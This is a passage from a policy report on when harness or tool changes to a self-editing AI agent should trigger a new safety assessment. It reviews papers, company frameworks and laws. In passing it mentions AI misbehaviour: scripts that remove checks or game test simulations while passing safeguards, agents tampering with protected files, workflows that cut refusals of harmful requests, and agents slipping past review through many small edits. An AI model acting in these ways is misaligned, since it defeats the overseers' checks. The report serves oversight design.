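| Two-Gate rule on fresh tasks | Accepts if it fixes enough failures | Accepts if it fixes enough failures | Rejects |
| User approval in MOSS | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Rejects if the user reads the code |
| Proof of rules, as in ext | Accepts | Rejects if a rule requires the sanctions check | Accepts unless a rule forbids it |
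| EVOLVE's audit | Accepts | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |

The firm can deal with the second and third scripts by combining safeguards, for example a sanctions rule and a set of fresh tasks. The price-ranking script passes all the automatic safeguards because it does nothing wrong on the test orders, so the firm has to change those orders. It could add simulations of a late supplier to G, like those in the causal test, and keep only scripts that switch to another supplier within ten orders.

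The simulations should vary which supplier fails and when. If the late supplier were always the cheapest, a script could pass by always avoiding the cheapest supplier, which is no better than always choosing it. Writing the simulations influences what the agent comes to pursue as much as writing its instructions does, so the firm should let only the managers who may edit the controller file change G.

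## When a change of tools should trigger a new safety assessment

The tests used to decide whether an agent keeps a new tool cover one change at a time. In a *safety assessment*, the people responsible examine whether the system as a whole could cause serious harm. Repeating this after every edit is impractical, so companies and lawmakers choose *triggers*, events that call for a new assessment. Many triggers concern the model's training, so the purchasing agent could rewrite every file in its harness without setting those off.

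### The argument for auditing the harness

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that looking for a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) is not enough. It compares a frozen model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, although rearranging the workshop doesn't make them more dexterous.

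Their argument concerns an agent that revises a piece of work in rounds. Let V be the quality of a draft, from 0 to 1, and let η(t) be the gain in round t. All the gains together can't exceed the room for improvement:

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ 1 − V(first draft)

If the first draft scores 0.4, the later gains add up to at most 0.6, so they must shrink towards zero. The same holds for any lower ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then distinguish two cases:

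1. If the set of changes that the agent can reach stays fixed and quality has a ceiling, improvement levels off.
2. If the set grows fast enough for every round to gain at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling.

An agent can enlarge this set by writing a tool. In the paper's example, a software test sometimes fails for no good reason, so the agent can't tell whether its repairs work. It writes a script that isolates the test, and reuses the script in later rounds. The agent can now confirm repairs it couldn't check before, although its weights haven't changed.

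Applying this to a frozen model requires two assumptions. The *expandability* assumption is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay fixed. The *ceiling* assumption is that each model has a best achievable quality, whatever harness it builds. If both hold, an agent with frozen weights will eventually stop improving, but it may still improve in sudden jumps before then.

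### How unlimited growth fits a capped score

The second case can't occur if quality has a maximum of 1. An agent that started at 0.4 and gained at least 0.01 in every round would reach that maximum within 60 rounds. Unlimited growth requires a score with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of levelling off depends on the cap. For uncapped scores, they have only informal reasons to expect a plateau.

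The mathematics therefore supports a distinction between capped and uncapped scores, but gives less support for one between fixed and growing sets of tools than the paper's summary suggests. If the score is capped, improvement levels off even if the agent keeps adding tools. A fixed set of tools doesn't guarantee a plateau when the score is uncapped, unless something else limits quality.

Even if a model's improvement has a ceiling, a new tool can make its gains grow again after they have shrunk. Suppose a model could reach 0.9 with the best harness it can build, but its present harness limits it to 0.6. It starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which brings it to 0.575. An auditor might conclude that it has nearly finished improving. Then the model writes a script that raises the present limit to 0.8, and the next round gains 0.1. It never passes 0.9, but it is now more capable than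 the system the auditor assessed.

A ceiling is also reassuring only if it is below the level at which the system becomes dangerous, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that nobody has measured the ceiling. They also accept that a harness with permission to train the model escapes it. A harness that calls a second, stronger model would cause a similar problem, because the system's limit would depend on that model too, even though the first model's weights would stay frozen.

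### Levelling off in agents and in people

The paper shows that current agents level off, but it doesn't show why. In one experiment, two Claude models each had four rounds to fix 55 bugs from real software projects. After its first attempt, the stronger model's average gain was 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029. Part of this decline may come from the experiment's design, which dropped each bug once the agent had fixed it and so left fewer and harder bugs for later rounds.

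Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. Each saved set of changes altered about 77% as much code as the one before. In 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, the figure was about 86%. People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern doesn't require a frozen model or a fixed set of tools. The amount of code altered also doesn't measure ability.

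Researchers have proposed an experiment to test the expandability assumption but have not run it. The same model would work in four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can also write tools and keep them. Each harness would get the same tasks and run every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the model solves within many attempts. If the assumption is right, that share should level off at a higher point in harnesses that add new reach, and the plateau should rise during a run only in the tool-writing harness. If the share is the same in all four, an auditor who looked only at the weights would have missed nothing on these tasks.

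Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*. They ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 2,929 command-line tasks in three harnesses. The best harness solved 565 tasks and the three together solved 759, which is 34.3% more. But the three together made 14,598 attempts, compared with 5,405 for the best harness, and more attempts solve more tasks in any harness. On 1,247 tasks where each harness had the same number of attempts, the best one solved 285 and all three together solved 352, but the three together still had three times as many attempts as one. A fair comparison would give a single harness that many attempts. People also built these harnesses, so the result can't show that an agent can keep extending its own abilities.

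The same data show a weakness in another claim by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, that choosing the best of several agents' answers never raises the ceiling. Their proof defines an agent's ceiling as the best quality it reaches on any task. Suppose one agent can solve only task A and another only task B. Each agent has a perfect ceiling, and so does the pair, but the pair solves twice as many tasks. Adding a second agent with a different harness can therefore make a system more capable if tests can identify the correct answers, so an overseer should treat it as a change worth checking.

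Li and colleagues later trained the model on reworked versions of its successes. The share of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that it solved within three attempts rose from 57.0% to 74.2%. If only new weights triggered an assessment, none would have been required until this training, after the harnesses had produced the successes.

### How much one model's score varies with its harness

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. Programs checked the finished work and gave no credit if the agent had tampered with protected files or disclosed sensitive data. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness added 2.0 to 5.3 points. A company would normally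 assess a new model, but in these tests a new harness could change the score more than a new model did.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose. No harness was best for every model.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the gap between the best and worst of seven results partly reflects luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged set-up on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which scores differed by up to 6 points. The smaller gaps in Harness-Bench could therefore be mostly noise, though a 39-point gap could not. The same paper reports differences of 8 to 14 points for some pairings of model and harness, and again no harness led consistently.

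Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found smaller effects on success. For each model, the harnesses' success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, mostly within the margin of error. But the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

How the agents failed also depended on the harness. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode and a harness called OpenHands each solved 25 tasks, but OpenHands also accepted plausible but wrong solutions to six others, which OpenCode never did. A switch from OpenCode to OpenHands would not set off a trigger based on the success rate, although people would have to check the new agent's work more carefully.

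Other comparisons show larger effects on success. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

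The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than the gain from most new models. It depends on the pairing of model and harness, so an overseer can't predict it from the harness alone. These experiments mostly measured useful work in harnesses that people had written. An agent's own edits may have smaller effects, as they did in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, and a harness could change dangerous abilities by a different amount than useful ones.

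### What the companies treat as a trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis both when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

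The policy doesn't list a harness change as a trigger, and giving an existing model a new harness doesn't obviously count as deploying a more capable model. But one of Anthropic's risk thresholds could still cover the effects of better harnesses. The company will consider research automated if, among other conditions, the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, whether that automation comes from new weights or new tools.

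Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that Anthropic's current policy uses a different trigger, a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", which is roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods. That rule is out of date. In the version Anthropic now follows, it appears only in the October 2024 entry of its list of past changes.

OpenAI comes closer to requiring a new assessment when a harness changes. In May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI will update its safety report on a model covered by the EU's rules if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training, a serious incident, and a case in which the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The last example could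 cover a new harness for OpenAI's own coding agent but not a customer's harness, though the list is not exhaustive.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider one necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The company could misapply this exception by judging only the model and overlooking what newer harnesses let it do. The framework partly guards against that by treating a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, since harnesses keep improving.

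OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its main framework for severe risks, covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including agents that OpenAI uses only internally (quoted in Bobadilla-Suarez et al.). A new harness could therefore lead to an assessment, but only if the resulting agent was among the most capable anywhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

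OpenAI's newer guidance is still organized by stage, from model training to release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

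Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company updated in April 2026. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind tests its models with "appropriate scaffolding" but schedules the tests for the end of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Better scaffolding written a month later could therefore change the results, but it doesn't by itself require another test.

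### What the law treats as a trigger

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider must assess such a system before release and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition applies to the whole system, so new tools can count as a substantial modification even if the weights are unchanged. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

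The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The exception's purpose fits a strict reading better than a broad one, since nobody can assess a tool whose function is still unknown. A strict reading would cover only changes specific enough to assess beforehand, such as scripts that can read supplier records but can't place orders. A provider might instead claim that the sentence "the agent may write new tools" covers everything its agent later writes, in which case the trigger would almost never apply to a self-evolving agent.

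The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that provide general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, has the clearest trigger for harness changes in these rules. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists access to additional tools as an example. They also agree to update it if the way the model is integrated into other systems changes materially. OpenAI's framework repeats the Code's examples about training and integration but omits the one about tools.

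California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The reporting requirement refers to versions of the model, which suggests that a harness change alone would usually not count. This depends partly on each company's criteria, however, because large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries could cover a new internal harness even without a new model.

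In the United States, six companies have also made voluntary commitments under a White House accord signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so we don't yet know whether the standards will cover harness changes.

### Four kinds of trigger compared

These rules rely on new weights, changes to the system, measured ability and the calendar, in different mixtures. Each has different gaps and costs:

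| Trigger | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everything the agent gains or loses through its harness | Low, because new models are few and easy to identify |
| Harness change | An old tool that becomes harmful when circumstances change | Very high if every edit counts |
| Measured ability | Harm that comes without greater ability, and abilities nobody tests | High, because each version needs many test runs |
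| Calendar | Anything that happens between two dates | Predictable, but sometimes spent when little has changed |

If the purchasing agent saves one change each working day, it makes about 125 in six months. Over that period, a rule that requires reassessment when the model's weights change might never apply, and a six-monthly schedule would require one assessment. The firm can't carry out 125 full assessments, so it has to decide which changes need one. A sensible list would include changes that give the agent new permissions, alter its written goal or acceptance test, let a tool act without consulting the model, or add a call to another model. It should also include changes that remove a check or a source of information, as the price-ranking script did.

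An agent could replace most of its harness through small edits without making any change on the list, so the firm could also require an assessment after every 25 edits, however minor each one looks.

Measured ability seems to avoid the problem of choosing edits, but small changes are hard to measure. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and the firm tests the old and new versions on n separate tasks each. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then

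√(0.5/n)

With 50 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 10 percentage points. The firm would need about 800 tasks per version for a difference of 5 points to be twice the standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks would usually reduce the number needed.

If a firm uses test scores to trigger a new assessment, the tests should cover safety as well as ability, and a fall in a score should count as well as a rise. Shao and colleagues' optimised workflow would have looked like progress on a test of coding ability, although it made the agent refuse far fewer harmful requests.

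A fixed schedule at least guarantees that someone reassesses the system, but a problem can begin soon after an assessment. If the firm assesses the purchasing agent every six months, the first assessment comes just before the late deliveries begin, and the next is then about five months away. Monitoring can shorten that delay, but it adds computing overhead, about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, according to Constantin. For a purchasing agent, a simple alert when late deliveries pass a set level would add far less.

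None of these triggers is enough by itself. The firm could run quick automatic tests on every edit and carry out a full assessment after a listed edit, a new model or six months, whichever comes first. Requests for the model company to fully assess the model itself should be much rarer, because the firm's edits affect only its own agent.

### When a customer's agent rewrites itself

Usually one company trains the model and another runs the agent, and a third may supply the harness. The model's developer may see the prompts that reach its model, but it doesn't normally see the scripts and notes on a customer's computers, so it can't know when those files have changed enough to need an assessment. Yet the company frameworks, the Code of Practice and SB 53 place their duties mainly on model developers.

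Under the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market takes over the provider's duties. The rule was written for changes made by people and companies, and it is less clear who has modified a system that edits itself. The customer chose to run the agent and gave it permission to make changes. But a supplier that sells self-improvement as a feature planned for such changes, so it has a weaker case that the customer is responsible for them. The rule would probably not apply to the purchasing agent anyway, because buying factory parts is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

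The rules for general-purpose models give even less guidance. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Editing a harness uses no training compute, so a customer's agent could become far more capable without the customer becoming the provider of a new model.

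Until the law is clearer, the companies can divide the work by contract, according to what each can see and control. The model company can test its model in harnesses that write and keep tools, and tell customers which kinds of harness it tested. The harness supplier can record every edit and detect those on the firm's list. When the purchasing agent makes an edit on that list, the software can stop it from placing orders until a named manager at the firm approves the new version.
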